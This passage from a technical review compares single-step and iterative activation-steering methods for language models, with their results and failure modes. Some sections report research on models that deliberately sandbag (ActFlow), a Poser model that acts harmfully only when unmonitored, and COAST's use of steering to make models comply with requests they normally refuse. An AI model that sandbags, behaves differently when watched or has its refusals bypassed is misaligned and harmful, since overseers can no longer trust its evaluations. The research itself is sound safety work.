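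The training penalty compares concepts only by their last velocities, which may also put the one-step version at a disadvantage. Suppose that good edits for two concepts are (3, 1) and (3, −1). A two-step edit can make the shared move (3, 0) first and then move by (0, 1) or (0, −1). The last steps point in opposite directions, so the penalty is low. In a one-step edit, the last step is the whole displacement, and the cosine between (3, 1) and (3, −1) is 0.8, so the penalty is higher. The penalty would also encourage the kind of path that Jin and colleagues found, with a shared start and a separate finish. It helps the three-step version, whose score fell to 0.932 without it, but they report no one-step version trained without it.

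The one-step version of FLAS may also have learned to make smaller or larger edits than the others. Fixing T at 2 doesn't fix the total distance, because the FLAS network sets the length of each velocity, whereas ODESteer rescales each one to length 1. T = 2 was also the standard setting for the three-step version, and the one-step version may do better at another value.

Results also vary randomly between training runs of the same version. The confidence intervals reflect the choice of concepts but not this variation. The dip at N = 4 suggests that the variation could be a few hundredths, which is too small to explain the gap between one step and three but could account for much of the gap between two and three.

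The size of the disagreement also depends on the baseline. ODESteer's gains are measured from a linear direction, and the 70% figure for FLAS is measured from prompting. On AxBench, a difference-of-means vector scored only 0.178 with the same model, although it was tested on concepts for which it had examples. Measured from that score, the first FLAS step accounts for about 79% of the gain and the next two for 21%, close to the split for ODESteer on Falcon. With either baseline, learning a direction that depends on the state and the concept brings a large improvement before any iteration. The further gain from iteration is clearer in FLAS, but the added computation could explain it.

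In robotics, the benefit of extra steps has varied with the model and the amount of training. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) varied the number of Euler steps in models that produce a robot's movements by following a learned velocity field. For one model, extra steps helped with longer tasks early in training but no longer helped by the end. For a smaller model trained mostly from scratch, the advantage grew during training to 15 percentage points. The benefit of more steps in FLAS might likewise change with a larger network or longer training.

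### UniSteer

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also learns a velocity field that takes a text description, but trains it by flow matching. This method mixes a real hidden state with random noise, in proportions that run from pure noise at t = 0 to the real state at t = 1. The network takes the mixture, the time and the description as input, and learns to predict the real state minus the noise. Following its predictions from t = 0 to t = 1 turns noise into a typical hidden state for that description.

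To edit a hidden state, UniSteer first follows the field partway back towards noise, using a description of the current state. It then follows the field forward again, using a description of the desired property. Going farther back allows a larger change.

The paper does not test the effect of the number of steps. Shi and colleagues chose a different number for each benchmark and also changed how far back toward noise the method goes. On AxBench, the method takes 30 steps back, to t = 0.4, before returning. On RECAST, which checks whether answers satisfy several constraints at once, it takes one step back, to t = 0.9, and one forward. This round trip adds 0.1 times the difference between two velocities, so it is close to a one-shot edit.

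Their AxBench results show again that iteration alone doesn't guarantee good control. They compared UniSteer with ODESteer and with LoReFT, which makes a single learned edit that depends on the hidden state:

| Model | Difference of means | LoReFT | ODESteer | UniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.68 |

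ODESteer did about as badly as the difference of means, and the one-step LoReFT beat it easily. UniSteer beat LoReFT on two of the three models. Tuning may partly explain ODESteer's result. Shi and colleagues describe T as the number of integration steps, but in the original method T is the strength, so it is unclear which they adjusted. Their test covers ten concepts and different models, so we can't compare these scores directly with those for FLAS.

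### Many steps to find a vector, one to apply it

Iteration can also help before the model runs. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) use it to find a steering vector for models that sandbag, or deliberately give wrong answers to test questions. Computing this vector as a difference of means normally requires examples of the model answering honestly, which a sandbagging model doesn't provide. Their method, ActFlow, needs only the correct answers to a few multiple-choice questions.

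ActFlow looks for one vector that, when added to the hidden state for every question, makes the model prefer the correct answers. It aims for the correct answer's score to be 5 above the highest wrong answer's score. At each step, it calculates how small changes to the vector would affect the scores, then adjusts the vector to move them a little closer to that target. It then edits the hidden state for each new question in one step, by setting the hidden state's component along the final vector to a fixed value.

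The number of search steps can greatly affect how well an edit works. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B had been fine-tuned to answer incorrectly unless it received a password. With ten labelled questions, a vector from a 40-step search raised its accuracy on new questions to 61%, while a vector from a single step left it at 1%. Both edits took one step when the model ran, so the whole difference came from the vector.

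More steps can also fit the labelled questions too closely. One version of ActFlow is designed to reach its target exactly. When Qwen was prompted to answer incorrectly and this version had only one labelled question, a one-step search gave 59% accuracy on new questions and a 40-step search gave 42%. Tan and colleagues suggest that the single step generalised better because it missed its target. With 40 labelled questions, the same version averaged 92% on those questions across six models but 61% on new ones. A version restricted to the five directions with the strongest effect on the answer scores averaged 84% on the labelled questions and 85% on new ones.

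### Tuning, computation and judges

FLAS and the other methods were not tuned equally. FLAS used T = 2 for every concept, while AxBench normally chooses the best strength for each concept, which favours the older methods. However, Jin and colleagues took the prompting score from earlier work, and they had to select their own unseen concepts because AxBench hasn't published its list. The comparison between step counts avoids this problem because every version was tested on the same 100 concepts.

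Extra steps also take more computation. Ten-step ODESteer lowered LLaMA's speed from 115 to 107 tokens per second. Three-step FLAS increased the time per token from 34 to 52 milliseconds on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, or about 6 milliseconds per step. At that rate, ten steps would add about 60 milliseconds, but the score was only 0.005 higher with ten steps than with three.

ODESteer and FLAS each edit one layer, so the number of edited layers, which may have affected the K-Steering comparison, is not a problem here. The choice of layer still matters, since moving the three-step FLAS edit from layer 20 to layer 15 lowered its score by 0.069, more than removing the third step did.

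All these step-count tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters. FLAS beat prompting by 0.253 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma but by only 0.022 on the 9-billion-parameter version. Jin and colleagues did not vary the number of steps on the larger model. Larger models may follow written instructions so well that extra steps would help little.

Automatic judges scored every result, and AxBench's three criteria don't include accuracy. In one example, the question was why stars are hard to see from a city, and the concept was numerical references. The FLAS answer said a US government agency had counted 181,000 artificial lights in the night sky, put environmental damage at $1,200, and said that rural areas might show 75 stars. It scored 1.2. The prompted answer gave a conventional explanation of light pollution without numbers and scored 0.

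## What happens when an edit pushes too far?

Entesari and colleagues describe two causes of oversteering. The edit can push the hidden state outside the range that the later layers learned to process, so the model produces poor text. The edit can also raise an imperfect score without producing the behaviour the score is meant to measure. Oversteering is different from overshoot, since an edit can ruin the text before it reaches the target defined by its score.

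The first cause can affect every kind of edit, because the later layers receive only the final state, and one large step can produce the same bad state as a hundred small ones. The second cause mostly affects iterative edits, which use the score to compute a new direction after every step.

### Leaving the normal range

Training fits the later layers to the hidden states that the earlier layers produce. It does not optimize how the later layers handle other vectors, so their output may be useless if an edit moves the state far enough from those it normally takes.

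An edit can quickly push too far, as coherence measurements on Qwen3.5-27B show. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between the hidden states of a fine-tuned copy and those of the original model. They added multiples of this difference at each of the original's first 16 layers. GPT-4o-mini rated the coherence of 313 responses from 0 to 100, and a response passed if it scored above 50.

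| Strength | Responses that passed | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94.05 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4.30 |

At strength 3, one response began with the same formatting marker four times. At strength 5, the response to the same prompt began with the markers that end a text. These were all one-shot additions with no score to exploit, so the first cause can ruin the output on its own.

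The same strength can have different effects in different edits. When Cao and colleagues added a vector from a different fine-tuned copy at layers 22 to 25, also at strength 3, all 313 responses stayed coherent. Both the vector and the layers had changed, so we can't tell which made the difference. But additions to the residual stream accumulate, and 16 additions will usually push it farther than four.

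The distance an edit moves a hidden state also needs a sensible unit. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) fine-tuned three models on facts that were new to them, which made the models worse at recalling facts they had already learned. It then tried to reverse this by adding or subtracting a single direction at the middle layer. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, which describes each hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. The best direction raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 17.8% to 23.8%, compared with 33.3% for a copy fine-tuned only on familiar facts.

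The 12 best edits, four for each model, were 1.93 to 4.09 times as long as the distance between the average hidden states of the two fine-tuned copies, which is the natural size for such an edit. All 12 still raised accuracy, including on test questions the researchers hadn't used to choose the edits.

In the same study, edits of equal relative strength had very different effects, so strength alone doesn't predict harm. Dimakopoulos and colleagues tested 480 edits along directions that their selection method had rejected, all at 0.4 times the model's average hidden-state length. Only 11% of the rejected directions improved accuracy for Llama, 24% for Gemma and 33% for Mistral.

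Strength still matters, however. As it increased, the gain in accuracy rose to a single peak and then fell. The 12 successful edits were also less extreme than "four times the natural displacement" sounds, because the natural displacement was small. They ranged from 0.35 to 0.75 times the average length of a hidden state.

The same base Llama model already produced poor text at slightly greater distances. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, steered it with sparse-autoencoder features at 0.8 times the average length, and an automatic judge rated the fluency of the results 0.56 out of 2. The task probably matters too, since a model has more chance to fall into repetition when it writes a paragraph than when it gives a one-word answer about a country.

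Dimakopoulos and colleagues suggest that later layers may correct imprecise edits by steering many different states towards similar outputs, though they did not measure this. The idea would fit the basins that Finlayson and colleagues found, in which the layers draw nearby states together.

### Raising the score without the behaviour

A score learned from examples is reliable only near those examples. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, x and y, and the property we want is x, but the learned score is x + y². In all the training examples y was close to zero, so the mistaken y² term had too little effect to be noticed.

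The state starts at (0, 0.1), where the gradient is (1, 2y) = (1, 0.2). A one-shot edit with a step size of 2 moves it to (2, 0.5), which scores 2.25. Four steps of 0.5 have the same total step size, but y doubles at each step, so the state ends at (2, 1.6) with a score of 4.56. Ten steps of 0.2 lead to about (2, 2.89), with a score of 10.4.

The desired property equals 2 in all three cases. The entire apparent advantage of the extra steps comes from the error in the score, which the loop counts as progress. Smaller steps follow the score more accurately, including its errors. They also carry y far from the training examples, so the second cause of oversteering can lead to the first.

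A linear probe doesn't have this problem, because its gradient is the same everywhere. A one-shot edit can still have the problem if a search produced its vector. In ActFlow, for example, more search steps sometimes fitted the labelled questions better and new questions worse.

PPLM's penalty for changing the model's token probabilities was an early remedy, and newer methods develop the idea in different ways.

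### Penalising changes to the output

Entesari and colleagues' method, minimally invasive steering vector optimisation (MISVO), searches for vectors to add just before the output head. After each round of samples, it compares each response's reward with the average of the others. It then adjusts the vectors to make the tokens of better responses more likely and those of worse responses less likely. A penalty limits how far the vectors push the hidden states.

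The simplest penalty would be the vector's squared length. But two vectors of equal length can have very different effects on the output, so MISVO penalises the change in token probabilities instead. The derivation takes five steps:

1. The output head multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W. Adding a steering vector u therefore changes the tokens' scores by δ = Wu.
2. Converting scores to probabilities multiplies each original probability pᵢ by e^δᵢ and divides by a total Z, so that the new probabilities p′ᵢ sum to 1.
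3. The KL divergence from the original probabilities is the average of log(p′ᵢ/pᵢ) under the new ones. Since log(p′ᵢ/pᵢ) = δᵢ − log Z, this equals Σp′ᵢδᵢ − log Z.
4. Let m and V be the mean and variance of δ under the original probabilities. For a small edit, Σp′ᵢδᵢ is about m + V, and log Z is about m + V/2.
5. Subtracting leaves a KL divergence of about V/2.

The penalty is therefore half the variance of the score changes. In matrix form, it is

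½ uᵀFu, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to each direction of u. The penalty's gradient is Fu, so computing it requires no backpropagation through the model. MISVO estimates F from the first round of samples, which come from the unedited model, and reuses it in every later round.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Raising the first token's score by 1 gives an estimated KL divergence of 0.125, close to the exact value of 0.111. Raising the third token's score by 1 gives an estimate of only 0.005, because it hardly affects the model's output. Raising all three scores by 1 gives an estimate of 0, since the probabilities stay the same.

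The approximation fails for large edits. Raising the third token's score by 10 brings its probability to 0.996. The true KL divergence is then about 4.6, but the penalty is only 0.5. The penalty is therefore an imperfect score too, and an optimiser could exploit it by making rare tokens likely, because it underestimates the divergence this causes.

Entesari and colleagues compared MISVO with best-of-N sampling from the unedited model, using the same number of responses for each. They also included Kanai and colleagues' sampling method. The SHP column groups show the highest reward found for each prompt, and the other groups show the percentage of tests passed on 120 programming problems from MBPP+.

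| Model | SHP: best-of-N | SHP: Kanai and colleagues | SHP: MISVO | MBPP+: best-of-N | MBPP+: MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 | 70.3 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 | 73.9 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 | not tested | not tested |

MISVO beat best-of-N in six of the seven comparisons and tied in the other. The programming gains were only slightly larger than the variation between runs, which was two to three points for the two smaller models. MISVO also took about twice as long with those models and used about three times as much memory. In the same time, best-of-N could have drawn about twice as many responses.

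These results provide little evidence about whether MISVO avoids exploiting the reward. On SHP, the same reward model guided the search and scored the winning response. Best-of-N has this weakness too, because it also picks whichever response the reward model scores highest. Programming tests are harder to exploit, but there too the search had access to the tests that determined the final result.

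There is better evidence about the size of the change. On 100 SHP prompts with LFM2.5-1.2B, the researchers measured the KL divergence at each token of responses from the unedited model, then added up the values:

| Method | Reward | Length of all vectors combined | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Penalty on squared length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
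| Kanai and colleagues | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | none | not measured |

The Fisher penalty made the vectors 28% shorter and reduced the KL divergence by 71%. If only the length had changed, the KL divergence would have fallen by about 49% under the quadratic approximation, so the penalty seems to have also made the vectors' directions less disruptive. The penalty on squared length prevented almost all steering. A weaker length penalty might have done better, but the paper reports only one setting.

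MISVO is "minimally invasive" only in a relative sense. Best-of-256 can't make any response more than 256 times as likely as before, which limits its KL divergence from the original model to ln 256, or about 5.5. MISVO's divergence of 47.5 was measured slightly differently, but it is still a much larger departure.

The average reward of the samples kept rising over the rounds for MISVO but fell in the later rounds for the method of Kanai and colleagues. Exploitation would push the reward up, so the fall suggests damaged text instead, although Entesari and colleagues note that the average can't establish the cause.

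### Bringing a hidden state back into range

A second remedy is to let the edit go too far and then repair the result. Luo and colleagues trained a network called the Generative Latent Prior (GLP) on one billion hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama model processing web text. They used flow matching, the method that also trains UniSteer's velocity field, but gave the network no concept descriptions, so it learns only what normal hidden states look like.

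The repair works like this:

1. Add the steering vector to the hidden state as usual.
2. Rescale the entries using the mean and spread of normal hidden states.
3. Mix the result with an equal share of random noise.
4. Remove the noise in about 20 small steps, asking the network for a new direction at each one.
5. Undo the rescaling and let the model continue from the repaired state.

The noise hides the fine details that made the state unusual, and the network replaces them with typical ones. The steering concept survives if it is strong enough to show through the noise. More noise allows a stronger repair but preserves less of the original state, including the steering concept. Luo and colleagues borrowed this procedure from image editing, where it turns a crude collage into a realistic picture.

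One check of the network compared hidden states it generated from pure noise with real ones, using the Fréchet distance, which measures differences in mean and covariance. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the distance fell from 0.68 with the smallest GLP to 0.53 with the largest, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real states. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the distance was 5.93 for GLP and 2.60 between real samples, which left more room for improvement.

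The repair makes the model's predictions worse when nothing needs fixing. When Luo and colleagues passed unedited hidden states through it, the 8-billion-parameter model's prediction loss rose by 0.051, which means the model gave the correct next token about 5% less probability on average. For a weak edit, the repair may therefore do more harm than the edit itself. In their sentiment tests, the repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average hidden state.

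With strong edits, repaired steering gave a better combination of concept strength and fluency in tests on 500 sparse-autoencoder features, three personality traits and sentiment. For positive sentiment, difference-of-means steering at 1.2 times the average hidden-state length was as fluent as repaired steering at 1.6 times. For one of the personality traits, difference-of-means steering at 2.0 times was as fluent as repaired steering at 3.0 times. The repair removes part of the extra strength, but concept scores were still higher at the same fluency.

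When asked to continue a sentence about government plans, the model with ordinary sentiment steering wrote "to build a new 1,000,000,000,000" and kept adding zeros. After the repair, it wrote about a new 1,000 km railway line.

But a hidden state can be typical and still be wrong. In another example, the prompt was a cubic equation and the steering feature stood for proper nouns and dates. The unrepaired model produced a long list of multiple-choice options. The repaired model wrote fluently about a "supercomputer equation" published in 1983, but it never solved the problem.

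GLP also takes a lot of computation to run. The version for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3.4 billion parameters, so about 20 passes take roughly eight times as many multiplications as the language model needs for one token. GLP treats each token's hidden state separately, so it can't detect a state that is normal in general but wrong for its context. Larger versions had lower loss and gave better steering. Each 60-fold increase in training computation halved the gap between GLP's loss and its estimated minimum.

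### Choosing the least damaging edit

A third remedy is to find a better endpoint before making the edit. Many different hidden states express a concept equally strongly. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind PID Steering) introduces COAST, a method that picks the state that disturbs the model's other features least.

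COAST scales the hidden state h and the target direction d to length 1. The user chooses how closely the edited state x should align with d, by setting the cosine between them. In three dimensions, the states with the chosen cosine form a circle around d, like a line of latitude around a pole. Rotating h straight towards d until it reaches the circle would give the nearest of these states. COAST instead minimises the collateral damage

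(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over hidden states from ordinary text. A change is therefore costly in directions where hidden states usually have large values. If the mean square is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, moving by 0.5 costs 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second.

COAST finds the minimum with a loop. It computes the gradient of the damage, removes any part that would change the state's length or its alignment with d, takes a step along the circle, and repeats. The researchers prove that this reaches the minimum if the steps are infinitely small. If Σ is the same in every direction, the minimum is the nearest state, as with the simple rotation.

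On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy fell as collateral damage rose on all six benchmarks, with correlations below −0.9. Many other measures of an edit's size would probably show the same pattern, so the comparisons with other methods are more informative. In these, steering succeeded if the model complied with a request it would normally refuse. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, adding a vector succeeded 30–40% of the time but reduced performance on unrelated tasks by 10–20%. COAST was up to 20% more accurate than vector addition at the same success rate, and it steered more successfully than simple rotation while preserving performance. It added 0.9–4% overhead at inference.

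COAST and GLP protect against different kinds of harm, so they can rank the same edits differently. In the example above, suppose the mean in both directions is zero. A move of 1 is then half a standard deviation in the first direction and a full one in the second. The first move leaves the hidden state looking more normal, but under COAST it rates as four times as damaging because the model uses that direction heavily. Testing both methods on the same task would show which harm matters more.

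### Are small steps safer?

Editing in small steps allows a method to stop once the edit is large enough. Wang and colleagues end their loop as soon as the classifier passes its target, whereas a fixed vector moves every state by the full amount. Small steps can also follow a curved path that stays within the range of normal states when a straight line would leave it. This may help explain why FLAS remains stable at high strengths.

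A small step size limits the length of each step but not the total distance. A hundred steps of length 0.05 can move a state by 5. Projection onto a ball limits the total, but some directions within the ball are still harmful, and the rejected directions in Dimakopoulos and colleagues' test show how common these can be. Gradient steps are especially likely to follow a harmful direction if the score mistakenly rises along it.

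The direction of the steps seems to matter more than their number. GLP takes about 20 steps, yet it makes damaged text more fluent because each step moves the hidden states towards normal ones. COAST's steps reduce a measure of harm while the strength of the concept stays fixed, so taking more steps doesn't push the concept further. MISVO changed the output far less with the Fisher penalty than without it.

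The most direct evidence on small steps comes from ODESteer, where ten steps did slightly better than one according to judges that weren't used in the steering. Recomputing the direction didn't cause much exploitation there. However, ODESteer's score is probably close to linear, so errors would not grow much from step to step. A neural-network score with hundreds of steps, as in *Pref-CTRL* or the method of Wang and colleagues, would be a harder test.

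## Does either kind of edit work reliably from one input to the next?

An edit can improve answers on average and still make many of them worse. Suppose one method raises the quality of every answer by 1, while another raises two answers in three by 2 and lowers the third by 1. Both have an average gain of 1, but only the first is reliable. Most of the results so far have been averages, which don't show this difference.

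### How often a fixed vector backfires

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024, a different group from ActFlow's) examined how steering affected each input separately. They used 40 sets of two-choice questions about behaviours and attitudes, such as a wish for power or a willingness to accept new goals. For each set, they computed a vector by contrastive activation addition and tested it on held-out questions in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

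They measured the model's propensity at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Propensity is the model's score for the answer token that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer token. They then fitted a straight line to the seven values, and the slope of this line is the steerability. With a slope of 2, each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the wanted answer by about 7.4. With a slope near zero, the vector has almost no effect, and with a negative slope it makes the wanted answer less likely.

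Slopes varied widely between inputs for every behaviour, and in several datasets almost half the inputs had negative slopes. Some behaviours hardly responded. The choice of layer doesn't explain this, because a new search on the worst datasets nearly always selected the same layer.

A little calculus shows how a vector can backfire. If m(h) is the propensity at hidden state h, a weak edit changes it by about

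α ∇m(h)·v

The vector v is fixed, but the gradient depends on the input. With v = (3, −1), an input whose gradient is (1, 1) gains 2 per unit of strength, while one whose gradient is (0.2, 1) loses 0.4.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. In some datasets the vector worked better when the wanted answer was "A", in others when it was "B", and it generally worked better for "Yes" than for "No". This bias persisted even though the researchers had balanced these options in the training examples. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

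They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts usually stayed easy (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the vectors were less effective on average. The vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts that led the unedited model to behave similarly. This is inconvenient because people often use steering to get behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

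### What predicts a reliable vector

The datasets ranked similarly by steerability in both models, which suggests that the cause lies largely in the behaviours or the examples of them. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, therefore examined the hidden states that produce each vector. The study tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of the same datasets, using 250 training pairs per vector and 500 test questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test inputs, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

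The first predictor is directional agreement, which Braun measured as the cosine between each training pair's difference and the steering vector, which is the average of all the differences. Datasets with higher cosines had larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which steering backfired, and both correlations were statistically significant.

When differences point in different directions, their average can be a poor match for each of them. The differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), which is close to both. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long, but they average to (1, 0), which captures little of either. Each difference is 1.05 times as long as the average in the first case and 3.16 times as long in the second.

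In Braun's data, this ratio was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset were equally long, the average cosines would be about 0.5 and below 0.25, respectively. Even the best vectors therefore only roughly matched their own training pairs.

The second predictor is how well the steering direction separates the two groups of training examples. Braun projected every hidden state onto the line through the two group means and calculated

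d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where the means μ and variances σ² are those of the projected states. In the politeness example, the polite sentences project to 8, 13 and 9 and the rude ones to 1, 2 and −3, so d′ is about 4.6. Higher values also went with larger effects and fewer failures.

Across several ways of writing the training prompts, steering backfired on 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs in the six most steerable datasets. In the six least steerable, it backfired on about half, which is no better than adding the vector with a random sign.

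Choosing a better strength for each input probably wouldn't fix this. The lengths of the differences, relative to their average, varied about as much in steerable datasets as in unsteerable ones, so Braun attributes the failures to direction. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help much either, because with 150 pairs, most vectors already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs.

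Braun concludes that some behaviours are too non-linear for one global direction to represent. This is plausible, but the study didn't test whether a non-linear edit would steer them better. It was also correlational and used one model. An earlier paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), reports much the same findings, but from the same model and datasets, so it isn't independent confirmation.

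One of Braun's experiments complicates this explanation. Adding instructions or solved examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors were no more reliable. They still backfired on between 29% and 43% of inputs, depending on the type of prompt. This is probably because every pair now contained the same contrast between instructions, so the differences shared that contrast whether or not it controlled the answer. High agreement can therefore be a sign of a good direction, but it doesn't guarantee one.

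Linear classifiers separated the groups almost completely, even in datasets where the groups overlapped along the steering vector. This is only weak evidence that a better linear direction exists, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 hidden states used to fit the classifiers. Each state has 4,096 dimensions, and with that many, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 examples, even if their labels are random.

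### A vector from a single example

Researchers can't average over many pairs when they have no examples of the unwanted behaviour. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes an alternative that needs only one prompt. The method adjusts a vector by gradient steps until adding it makes a chosen response to that prompt more likely, or an unwanted one less likely. As in ActFlow, the researchers then apply the finished vector unchanged to other inputs.

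They tested this on a model from Poser, a collection of models fine-tuned to choose between harmful and harmless actions in role-play scenarios. This model chose the harmless action when the scenario implied that someone was monitoring it and the harmful action otherwise. The researchers trained each vector on one monitored scenario, so they never used an example of the model misbehaving. The best vector had these effects on the test set:

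| Edit | Scenario | Change wanted? | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector | Monitored | Yes | 93.4% |
| Subtract the vector | Unmonitored | Yes | 83.4% |
| Subtract the vector | Monitored | No | 1.1% |
| Add the vector | Unmonitored | No | 15.9% |

Subtracting the vector made the model behave well in most of the scenarios where it would otherwise have misbehaved. Poser had tested contrastive activation addition with only well-behaved examples, and the resulting vector led to harmful choices whether it was added or subtracted.

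These results come from the vector that performed best on the test, so a new vector would probably do worse. Effectiveness varied with the training example, although the median vector among the longer vectors also performed well. In a separate test on refusals, effectiveness varied widely between training examples. The researchers suggest checking each vector on a few validation examples before using it. They did not compare repeated runs on the same training example, so we can't tell how much of the variation came from the optimisation.

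Vectors trained on different examples also pointed in very different directions, even when they had similar effects. Many directions may produce the same behaviour, and the training example may determine which one the search finds.

Another test showed that a vector can meet its objective without doing what the researchers intended. When Gemma-2-2B-it's answer starts with a false statement, such as that Einstein is best known as a musician, the model typically writes "Just kidding!" and corrects itself. Steering removed the phrase from every response, but the model still switched to the correct facts, without warning.

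### Choosing layers for each input

An edit can also adapt to each input without repeated steps, by adding the vector at a different layer. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured steerability at every layer for each input in 13 of the same datasets. Using each input's best layer instead of one fixed layer raised average steerability by 55% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. On average, the best layer was 3.8 layers from the fixed one for Llama and 6.5 for Qwen.

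These gains are an upper limit, because finding the best layer required knowing the desired answer and trying every layer. For practical use, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt. Editing at the predicted layer consistently worked better than editing at a fixed layer, including on prompts unlike the network's training data.

Nelwan and Wicaksono extended this idea to several layers and tested a simpler explanation for the gain. They asked two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3 and Aya, yes/no questions about six personality traits. For each question, they tried all 4,960 sets of three layers to find the largest possible increase in the probability of the answer that showed the trait. A network that ranked layers from the prompt achieved 93% of this increase for Llama and 66% for Aya, excluding questions where the model already gave the wanted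 answer a probability of at least 99%.

They then replaced the ranking with two fixed sets of layers, one for questions where "Yes" showed the trait and one for questions where "No" did, and used a classifier to predict which applied. With three layers per edit, the full ranking beat this method in only 4 of 12 comparisons for Llama and none of 12 for Aya. Most of the practical benefit therefore came from knowing which answer to push towards, which fits the bias towards particular answers that Tan and colleagues found. However, the fixed sets took far more computation to find, and with equal computation the ranking did better in 8 of the 12 comparisons for Llama.

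Averages can hide how many answers an edit makes worse. One method used the same layers for every question, those with the largest average effects. With one layer, it reversed 12 correct answers (those showing the trait) in 2,400 evaluations. With five, it reversed 249 and corrected only 228, a net loss. When the researchers used the true answer to choose layers for each question, they saw no reversals with up to three layers. Their practical method, which does not use the true answer, reversed about one answer per hundred in its worst setting.

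On 155 of the 206 test questions where the model strongly favoured the unwanted answer, it kept that answer under every method tried, including the exhaustive search. The vectors and their strengths were fixed in advance, so a different direction might have worked.

### Does feedback make an edit more reliable?

The argument for iteration is that each step can adjust to the current hidden state, unlike a fixed vector. If an input's hidden state starts in an unusual place or an edit changes it unexpectedly, the next step can correct for that. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar argument for PID Steering, although its corrections don't adjust to individual inputs.

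The argument combines adapting the correction to the input with repeating it, but adapting takes only one step. If the gradient ∇m(h) replaces the fixed vector v in the formula above, the propensity changes by about α‖∇m(h)‖². This can't be negative, so a small enough step never moves m in the wrong direction. Repeating the step updates the direction as the state moves, but the first step already accounts for differences in the gradient between inputs.

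Unlike a fixed vector, this solution requires knowing which answer, "A" or "B", shows the behaviour in each question, because m depends on it. Nelwan and Wicaksono's classifier supplied the same kind of information and accounted for most of their gain. Open-ended requests have no such answer token, so a method has to rely on a learned score.

A loop can correct only the errors that its score measures. Suppose a probe reads a quantity x from the hidden state, and the loop raises x to 5 for every input. For two-thirds of inputs, a higher x produces more of the wanted behaviour, but for the rest, the later layers respond in the opposite way and produce less of it. More steps or a stricter stopping rule would not correct this, because they would only bring x closer to 5.

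The Othello-GPT edits in the last layers failed in a similar way. The probe showed the new board, but the predicted moves stayed the same. Scoring the model's output instead avoids that problem but can miss other failures. Nelwan and Wicaksono found cases where the model gave the answer that matched a trait, then denied having the trait in its explanation. A loop that checked only the "Yes" or "No" would count those cases as successes.

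Feedback is more convincing when it measures the outcome itself. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steers models that control robots. To change the height of a movement, for example, the method sets a target height, measures the difference from the current height and adjusts the edit as the robot moves. If the edit has the wrong effect, it can be seen in the measured height. Such direct measurement is rarely possible with language models, because properties like honesty depend on the whole answer and often on facts outside it.

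A loop also has more settings to get right, including the step size, the number of steps, the stopping target and how the score is trained. In one test, whether *Pref-CTRL* outperformed its predecessor depended on a single term in its training loss.

Steering settings that suit one model may not suit another. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) analyses a method that uses the model's current state to decide how strongly to steer the next token. In a simplified version, each token multiplies the state's distance from its resting point by φ − gκ, where φ is how much of the state carries over between tokens, g is how strongly the model responds to steering, and κ is the controller's gain. With φ = 0.8, g = 0.5 and κ = 1, the multiplier is 0.3 and the state settles smoothly. In a model that responds four times as strongly (g = 2), the same controller gives a multiplier of −1.2, so the state swings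 back and forth by increasing amounts.

Results aren't always this sensitive to tuning. Nelwan and Wicaksono also used feedback to choose the number of layers, adding them one at a time until the probability of the predicted answer stopped rising. This kept nearly all the benefit of using three layers while editing an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. They tried 432 combinations of settings, and their original choice was within 1.1% of the best.

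### What a fair test would measure

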